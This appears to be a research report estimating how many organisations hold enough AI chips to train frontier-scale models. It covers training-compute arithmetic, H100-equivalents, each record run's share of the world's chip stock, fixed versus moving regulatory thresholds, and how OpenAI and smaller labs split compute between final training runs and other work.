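# How many actors hold enough compute to train frontier-scale AI models

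## How training compute, chip holdings and actors are counted

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train one by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, on thousands of specialised chips that work together for months. Only some organisations can do this, because the chips are expensive and in limited supply, and the largest training runs keep growing.

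The number of actors that can train frontier-scale models depends on what is counted. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025) reported in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and 2 with more than 10^26. One developer can release several models, so these figures are not counts of developers. Counting the companies that own enough chips for such a training run gives a different list, and counting those that rent enough gives a third.

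Regulators have the most direct interest in how many actors can train frontier-scale models. The EU and California both attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and each additional model above the threshold adds to the work of enforcement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends using such thresholds to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The number also matters for competition policy, which is concerned with whether two firms or twenty can build a leading model. Anyone drafting an international agreement to limit large training runs needs to know how many parties it must include, since one capable actor outside the agreement could defeat it.

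### From chips to training compute

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into making one model. A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the two are easy to mix up. The usual way to get from one to the other is a product of four terms, which both Erben and colleagues and the European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, set out:

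training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilization is the fraction of that peak the run achieves. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips.

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the long-standing format for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes roughly 3,300 H100s, a run of 10^26 takes 33,000, and a run of 10^27 takes 330,000.

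Developers often publish a model's size but not its hardware. In that case, multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from) gives an estimate of training compute. The six comes from the operations per parameter for each token, about two in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass, when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues differs by only about 6%. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would have needed about 68 days at 40% utilization. This is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for the largest models.

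Neither formula specifies which calculations to count. The European Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments, safety testing and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Erben and colleagues would prefer to exclude synthetic data because it moves easily between training runs and is hard to audit, though they concede that the text of the EU law lists it. Epoch AI, a research group whose public database underlies most counts of large models, gives a main figure that covers pretraining (the long first stage) and records fine-tuning separately. A model close to a threshold could therefore fall above or below it depending on which rule is used.

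The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI sorts its records into those it trusts to within a factor of 3, a factor of 10 and a factor of about 30. The last group includes GPT-4, whose estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training duration. A model in that group with a central estimate of 10^25 FLOP might have taken anywhere from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

### How far the chip count can move

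Forty per cent and 90 days are assumptions, and the answer is quite sensitive to them. This is the number of H100s that 10^26 FLOP requires under others, with 16-bit numbers throughout:

| Length of run | 20% utilization | 40% utilization | 60% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 98,000 | 49,000 | 33,000 |
| 90 days | 65,000 | 33,000 | 22,000 |
| 120 days | 49,000 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
| 270 days | 22,000 | 11,000 | 7,200 |

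The first three rows cover the ranges that Erben and colleagues consider normal, two to four months and 20% to 60%. The largest entry in those rows is six times the smallest.

A utilization of 40% is in the middle of the 30% to 50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large distributed runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends aiming above 40%. Utilization tends to fall as models grow because the developer has to split the work over more chips, which must exchange results. When chips work in sequence, some also sit idle at the start and end of each batch.

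Two reports from 2026 measured much lower utilization. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a fairly small model, reports an average of about 21% in a 23-day phase on up to 512 chips, with peaks of 31%, and an average of 8% in a later phase. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running and 18% once the average includes the slow periods after restarts. At 18%, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need the equivalent of 72,000 H100s instead of 33,000. So chip purchases can overstate an actor's training capacity, and a less experienced team may need twice the hardware of a good one. The Beam run used Nvidia's newer B300s, though, which have about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed on paper, so each chip at 18% did about as much work as an H100 at 40%.

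A developer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, up to a point. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than roughly nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer that started later would overtake them with better chips and algorithms, though the uncertainty is wide (6 to 14 months). At 40% utilization, 11,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in nine months.

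### H100-equivalents

Actors hold many kinds of chip, so a count needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit performance, for which the H100's peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice the 16-bit figure used above. The ratio between two chips is usually about the same in either format. But a developer that trains in 8-bit can perform up to twice as many operations on the same hardware, and neither Epoch AI nor the European Commission discounts operations for being less precise. If a run used 8-bit numbers throughout and kept the same utilization, 10^26 FLOP would take about 16,000 H100e. Epoch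 AI understands that the major laboratories now widely train in 8-bit. The 33,000 figure may therefore be too high for them, though it is too low for a team with poor utilization. It seems best to treat it as accurate to within a factor of two or three.

H100e also measures nominal capacity, and delivered chips may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a world total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation.

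### Owners, users and developers

An actor can have enough compute as an owner, a user or a developer. An owner has title to the chips, a user runs work on them and can direct them at a single training run, and a developer has trained a frontier-scale model.

Chip ownership is a poor indicator of who can train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The owner can even be a competitor, as with the Colossus 1 data centre, which Epoch AI lists as owned by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and used by Anthropic. A list of large owners would therefore omit two of the leading laboratories and include cloud companies whose main business is renting chips to others.

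Counting users comes closer, but a user cannot always put all of its chips on one training run. Google DeepMind, for example, cannot use the large share of Google's compute that Google rents out or gives to other parts of the business. When a cloud company serves a laboratory's model to its own customers, the laboratory may be unable to move those chips to research. The chips a laboratory does control are mostly busy with customers' requests and experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a very large run that would probably have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which a researcher it interviewed called "pretty irresponsible".

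Where the chips are also matters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, even on a cluster of 512 chips, placing a job on machines at random can make it two to three times slower because the network between them becomes congested. An actor with 33,000 H100e spread around the world in small lots probably could not match the performance of the same chips in one place.

Counting only developers that have finished a model of a given size is the strictest test, because a finished model shows that the developer had the chips, control over them and the skill to use them. This count misses actors that could have trained such a model but did not, and those that trained one without disclosing it. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have been above it but lacked confirmed training details. They thought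 it would be useful to identify which organisations could train such models, but left that outside the scope of their search. The number of actors able to carry out a training run of a given size probably lies between the number of developers that have done one and the number of users with enough H100e in total.

### Fixed thresholds and the moving frontier

The remaining choice is which compute threshold to use. A fixed threshold stays at one amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. As chips improve and become more numerous, more developers pass it every year, and the models just above it fall further behind the best. Rahman and colleagues calculated in April 2024 that if the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, by 2026 they would use over 1,000 times as much compute as a 10^24 FLOP model. That projection was slightly too high. The largest known run as of July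 2026, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which is about 500 times as much as a 10^24 FLOP model.

A moving frontier threshold rises with the largest training run. This report counts a model as frontier-scale if its training compute is within a factor of ten of that run's. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 16,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. An actor with 11,000 H100s could still reach 10^26 FLOP in nine months, but the largest run would have grown about threefold by then, putting the threshold above 10^26.

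The choice of bar can reverse the apparent trend. Kumar and Manning counted models both ways, in the same subset of Epoch AI's database:

| Models | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 |

The field was growing by any of the fixed thresholds but shrinking after 2021 by the moving one. Both can be true if more developers were reaching the scale of a few years earlier while fewer kept pace with the leader. The figures alone cannot establish this, because they count models rather than developers and the database omits many obscure models, though fewer near the top of the compute range.

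Kumar and Manning also explain why the number of developers training at the largest scale is limited. They define the "largest model share" as the fraction of all compute used in a year to train released models that went to the largest run. A share of 50% means at most two developers can have trained at that scale, while 5% leaves room for twenty if each trained one such model. In their data, the share was 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022.

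Epoch AI instead calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out (Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the documentation for the same database, uses the top ten). This is a sensible way to choose a sample for studying trends, and the finding on longer training runs relies on it. But the number of frontier models can't show how concentrated compute is, because the definition fixes that number in advance. If one company trained a model with a hundred times more compute than anyone else had used, there would still be five models in the top five, just as there would be if fifty companies trained models of almost equal size. The factor-of-ten rule would give a count of one in the first case and fifty in the second. The names in a top five can be informative, for example if a single company holds every place, but the list can never include more than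 five developers.

The factor-of-ten rule depends entirely on the compute estimate for one run, and even the records that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three. If Grok 4 took a third of the estimated compute and was still the largest run, the threshold would fall from 5 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^25, and developers with about 5,400 H100s would meet it.

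## The largest training runs as a share of the world's AI chips

xAI probably used between 1% and 2.5% of the world's AI chips to train Grok 4. Training GPT-4 three years earlier took about 1%, with a twenty-fourth as much compute as Grok 4. This fraction, the run share, has stayed small because the supply of chips has grown nearly as fast as the largest training runs. The world has had enough chips for dozens of record-sized runs at once, so the total supply can't by itself explain why so few developers train at that scale.

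### Four training runs

The run share is the number of chips a run uses divided by the world AI compute stock at the time, both in H100e. Developers rarely publish chip counts, so most of the figures below are estimates from training compute that assume a 90-day run at 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput.

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying their product by six gives a training compute of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI probably finished the run in less than 90 days. In Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models, run length grows 1.4-fold a year and reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies about 25 days for May 2020. A 25-day run would have needed about 370 H100e, compared with about 100 for a 90-day run. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia chips then available had a combined peak of about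 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 85,000 H100s. That is less than the 100,000 H100e that a single data centre, xAI's Colossus 1, had when it opened in 2024. GPT-3's run share was therefore about 0.4% of the 2020 stock, or 0.9% if OpenAI achieved only 20% utilization.

The chip count for GPT-4 comes from a leak. Transformer cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. The A100 has slightly under a third of the H100's peak speed, so these chips equal about 7,900 H100e. To perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, they must have run at 31% to 35% of their peak, which is plausible but isn't independent confirmation, since the compute estimate itself relies on secondhand reports about the hardware. Nvidia's available chips amounted to about 710,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2022, around the time of the run, so the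 run used about 1.1% of them. Including Google's own chips would make the share a little smaller.

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to running 163,000 H100e for 90 days. xAI trained it on Colossus, which was large enough for such a run, having grown to 200,000 H100e by February 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to 6.9 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2024, 9.6 million by the end of March 2025 and 12.6 million by the end of June. If chips take a quarter to install, about 9.6 million H100e were operating when xAI released the model in July, and the run used 1.7% of them. The share would be 2.4% with the end-of-2024 total and 1.3% with the June total.

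The estimate of Grok 4's training compute is less certain than the estimate of the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 estimates rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". Transformer reported suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, alongside other estimates closer to 10^26. Those figures would put the run's share of the world's AI chips at 3.4% and 0.3%. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken 325,000 H100e, more than Colossus 1 had, so xAI would have needed a longer run or 8-bit training.

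Epoch AI's summary of its databases still listed Grok 4 as the largest training run in September 2026. The best estimate for a larger 2026 model, about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, comes from one analyst who posts on an internet forum and thinks the model was probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The leading laboratories each had one or two gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025, and the analyst assumes that one of them used about 300 megawatts for pretraining. That would power 200,000 H100s, which could complete the run in three months at 40% utilization using 8-bit numbers. The estimate is not based on any disclosure about the model itself, and it is proportional to the assumed power. With 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, the run share would be 1.3%. If chips took two quarters to install, Epoch AI puts the operating stock at 12 million, which would raise the share to 1.7%.

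| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips occupied (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | Run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 370 | 85,000 (Nvidia only) | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7,900 | 710,000 (Nvidia only) | 1.1% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 163,000 | 9.6 million operating | 1.7% |
| 2026 model (an individual's estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 200,000, in 8-bit | 16 million operating | 1.3% |

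The differences between the last three shares are probably not meaningful, because they depend on the assumed number format. Grok 4's share would halve if xAI trained it in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, and the 2026 share would double if the developer used 16-bit numbers. Training compute rose about 60-fold from GPT-4 to the 2026 estimate, but under any reasonable assumptions the share stayed at a percent or two.

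### Why the share is so small

A training run's share of the world's AI chips is the developer's share of those chips multiplied by the fraction of its own chips that it uses for the run. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 10% to 15% of the world's operating stock. A run on 200,000 H100e would have used about 12% of OpenAI's chips. If OpenAI held 11% of the operating stock, that run would have used about 1.3% of it.

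Experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to media reports that Epoch AI summarises. Companies outside the leading laboratories use AI chips to choose which posts and adverts people see, run open-weight models, generate images and video, and do work in biology and robotics.

The size of individual data centres also limits a training run's share of the world's chips, because training works best when the chips are close together. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's summary, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e. The world stock of chips sold was then around 33 million H100e, if it grew by the factor of 2.6 that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for the year to mid-2026. A 90-day run on the whole site would use about 2% of that stock and could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times Grok 4's total.

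The inverse of the run share is the number of such runs the stock could support at once, which is 59 for Grok 4 (9.6 million divided by 163,000). Reaching 59 would require every operating AI chip in the world to be in a cluster suitable for training and used for nothing else.

Even then, 59 would be the maximum number of simultaneous runs, and the number of actors able to do one could be lower or higher. A company with a quarter of the stock could do about 15 of the runs by itself, so four such companies could do them all. If a thousand companies had 0.1% each, the maximum would still be 59, but none of them could match Grok 4 in 90 days alone. Actors could also rent the same chips in turn. A cluster that is free all year has time for four 90-day runs, so in principle over 200 users could each train one such model within a year.

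### The largest model share

Kumar and Manning's largest model share has a much smaller denominator, the compute that went into training released models in a given year, and it gives much larger percentages:

| Year | Largest model | Largest model share | Most models of that size that could fit | Models within a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNet-101 | 78% | 1 | not given |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 46% | 2 | 7 |
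| 2022 | Minerva | 15% | 6 | 16 |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 37% | 2 | 11 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 10% | 10 | not given |

The 2023 share is calculated from Kumar and Manning's totals, in which Google's Gemini Ultra accounts for 5 × 10^25 of the 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP for all the models in the dataset that year. They set aside the 2018 value, which belongs to an image-recognition model, as an outlier, and they removed the AlphaGo family of game-playing systems before calculating any shares.

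The share has fallen a long way since 2018, though unevenly, and the last two rows don't show a sudden opening-up of the field. Part of the fall in 2024 happened because nobody released a new record model that year. GPT-4o's estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is less than Gemini Ultra used the year before, while the total for all released models nearly tripled, to about 3.8 × 10^26. The records for 2024 were also incomplete when Kumar and Manning wrote. Any missing models would raise the total and lower the true share further, unless one of them was larger than GPT-4o. Over the longer period, though, the share has tended to fall because total training compute in their data grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, faster than the four- to fivefold growth they cite for frontier models.

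These ceilings limit the number of models. Kumar and Manning treat them as limits on the number of developers by assuming that no developer releases more than one model at this scale. They state this assumption and say their general argument holds without it. If one company trained two of the largest models, there would be room for fewer developers, so each ceiling is still a maximum for the number of developers.

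The maximum covers only released models. It leaves out any run that a developer kept secret or abandoned, and the actor behind such a run could have had just as many chips. Reaching the maximum would also require all the remaining compute to have gone into models as large as the largest, but in practice much of it goes into far smaller ones. By Kumar and Manning's fit, about 90% of training compute in 2023 went into models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra. Subtracting Gemini Ultra itself leaves about 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the ten others in that range, so they averaged a seventh of its training compute.

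The ceiling also depends heavily on what counts as the same scale. A share of 37% allows two models as large as Gemini Ultra, or up to 27 if a tenth of its compute is enough. The actual number of models above that lower threshold was 11. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers, so their projections give more weight to low shares.

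### Why the two shares differ so much

In 2024 the largest model share was about 10%, but GPT-4o's run share was probably about 0.5%. The two shares differ twentyfold because they have different denominators, and the difference can be traced using the chip sales figures.

If chips take three months to install, about 2.7 million H100e were operating on average during 2024. At 40% utilization, they could have performed 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP that year. Training the released models in Kumar and Manning's data took about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than 1% of that capacity. GPT-4o accounted for a tenth of that training compute, or slightly more than 0.1% of what the world's chips could have done in the year. If OpenAI did all of GPT-4o's training in 90 days, it used about four times that share of the world's capacity during the run, which gives the 0.5% figure.

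Users' requests, experiments, abandoned runs, unlisted models and idle chips must account for the other 99%. This is hard to reconcile with the forecaster Romeo Dean's estimate, which Kumar and Manning use, that training took about 40% of AI compute in 2024. They also mention an Epoch AI model that puts training's share at 90%, perhaps because it counts experiments as training. Neither figure can apply to all the world's AI chips unless the database omits nearly all the training that took place. Dean's presumably covers a much smaller pool, such as the leading laboratories' chips.

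The two shares can therefore move in opposite directions. If developers bought many more chips and used them all to serve customers, the run share would fall and the largest model share would not change. The largest model share is more informative about how many actors train frontier-scale models, while the run share is better for judging whether the supply of chips could stop others from joining them.

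### How long training runs can outgrow the chip supply

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Estimates of the growth of chips measure different things.

The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold surge in 2023 led by the H100. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year covers 2022 to 2025, so it averages the surge with the slower growth that followed. Another estimate is that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar pace for the leading individual machines, whose performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year.

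The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips has grown more slowly than the trends imply. Training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips 2.5-fold, so the share should double every year, rising from GPT-4's 1.1% in 2022 to about 8% by the middle of 2025. But training compute grew only 24-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, which is below its trend, while the stock of chips became about 14 times larger, partly because of a surge in 2023.

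Training runs have also grown longer, which reduces the number of chips needed for a given amount of compute. If runs last 1.4 times as long each year, fivefold growth in compute requires only 3.6 times as many chips. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029), when they reach a limit of roughly nine months. After that, all growth in compute has to come from more chips, faster chips or better use of them.

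In the next table, the largest training run starts at 1.3% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and run length, utilization and number format stay constant.

| Growth of largest run, per year | Growth of chips, per year | Run share reaches 10% | Run share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.5× | 2028 | 2031 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 2030 | 2033 |
| 5× | 3.3× | 2030 | 2034 |
| 5× | 2.3× | 2028 | 2030 |

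The 50% column mostly shows that the trend must break before a single run uses half the world's AI chips. Even 10% would be hard to reach, since that is about the share OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025, and no laboratory is likely to turn off its products for three months to train one model. A developer could reach 10% by first acquiring a much larger share of the world's chips. Otherwise, growth in the largest runs would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the chip supply by about 2030, and perhaps a good deal earlier.

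If the largest training run used 10% of the world's AI chips, at most ten runs of that size could happen at once, and only an actor that could put that many chips on a single job could carry one out. The moving frontier standard requires only a tenth of the largest run's compute, which would take 1% of the world's chips. The number of actors that could match the leader might therefore fall to a handful while a larger group stayed within a factor of ten.

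### GPT-5 and the 2026 models

Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the fall to advances in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining and refines a model's behaviour and skills. Most developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers made post-training far more productive by teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques allowed a developer to cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would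 now need $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

The new techniques let OpenAI manage with less compute, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, each of which costs more, and it requires high-quality data that OpenAI would have had to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

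Chips were also in short supply, though at individual companies rather than worldwide. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. Increasing GPT-4's compute 100-fold by adding H100s alone would have taken about 800,000 of them running for months. He also said that training a model a hundred times larger every two years would require a company's capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considered unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require about fivefold growth a year.

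The decline was only in the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An actor's largest training run can therefore get smaller even while its capacity for larger runs grows.

The episode also suggests that the largest run may not produce the best model. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even as the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly outperform its competitors' best models. A moving threshold rises with the largest run whether or not that run produced a leading model. Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one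 of those state-of-the-art models, is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 raised the threshold above that five months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. The estimate for Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold, but Epoch AI marks it as speculative.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it after that would at least double the total compute budget. Small increases in compute would then no longer bring large gains, and GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You thought the next pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would not come before 2027.

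The public evidence from 2026 is too thin to settle whether growth resumed. Grok 4 was still the largest known run more than a year after its release, although fivefold annual growth would have taken the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. But Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so it could easily have missed a larger run. If the forum analyst's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is right, a developer passed 10^27 sooner than You expected, and the record grew about 2.6-fold in roughly a year. That is half the rate of the older trend and about equal to the growth in the chip stock over the same period.

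The AI chips sold by mid-2025 could have supported about 78 training runs of Grok 4's size at once, and those sold by mid-2026 could have supported about 200.

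## OpenAI: what a laboratory needs beyond the final training run

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33,000 H100s for 90 days. OpenAI had about 50 times that capacity at the end of 2025 and used most of it for other work, chiefly serving ChatGPT users and running experiments. In 2024, experiments and other research took about nine times as much of its compute budget as the final training runs of the models it released. An actor with only enough chips for one run has no spare capacity for that research, so it may struggle to train a good model even if it can complete the run.

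### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so as electrical power. Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, gave 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats these as year-end figures and converts them to H100e:

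| End of year | Power | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 920 |

The conversion depends on which chips OpenAI rents. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold about three months earlier. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore powers about 690 H100e with H100s or 1,210 with GB200s, which is why OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years while its power grew only 9.5-fold.

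Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Epoch is unsure, for example, whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment or also cooling and other overheads, though it gives a 90% chance that they cover only computing equipment. As a check, it also estimated capacity from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. That method gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, which is close to the main estimate, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, which is about 30% above the main estimate for that date. Neither method is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could raise the total by up to about 25%.

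### Serving users

According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on serving users, and $1 billion on research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Training and research together make $5 billion of R&D compute, or 74% of total compute spending. Without the adjustment, R&D's share would be 69%.

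Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 OpenAI divided its cloud spending roughly evenly between serving users and R&D. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) put the cost of serving users at $8.8 billion, based on revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%. Nearly half of that $8.8 billion went on free ChatGPT users. OpenAI's total cloud bill was about $16.3 billion, which leaves $7.5 billion, or 46%, for R&D.

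OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a larger R&D share. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that the company paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D in 2025 and $6.0 billion for what the accounts call cost of revenue, which would include serving paying users. R&D was 64% of these payments. But these figures omit OpenAI's other cloud providers, and the accounts may not classify every expense as Epoch AI does. The R&D share probably fell from about three quarters to around half or a little more.

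These are shares of spending, and the shares of H100e could differ. Friar writes that OpenAI trains on premium hardware and serves high-volume requests on cheaper infrastructure. Research also has costs other than compute. In the same accounts, R&D expenses for 2025 total $19.2 billion, so even if the whole $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft was for compute, other costs such as salaries and stock came to $8.6 billion.

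### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between about April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges is about 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12, which comes to about $390 million. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated the training compute and converted that to chip-hours.

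The final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. The other $4.5 billion paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released. Nobody outside the company knows how much went to each. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Even a large error might not change the main finding. If every assumption about GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the R&D compute budget.

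One company in one year is thin evidence for a general pattern. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, compared those sums with the estimated cost of the models each company released, allowing three months between spending and release:

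| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Final runs' share | R&D multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The last column is total R&D compute spending divided by spending on final runs.

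The smaller firms also used most of their R&D compute for something other than final runs, but the exact shares are much less certain. Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training, their main text gives a utilization of 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive and raise their share.

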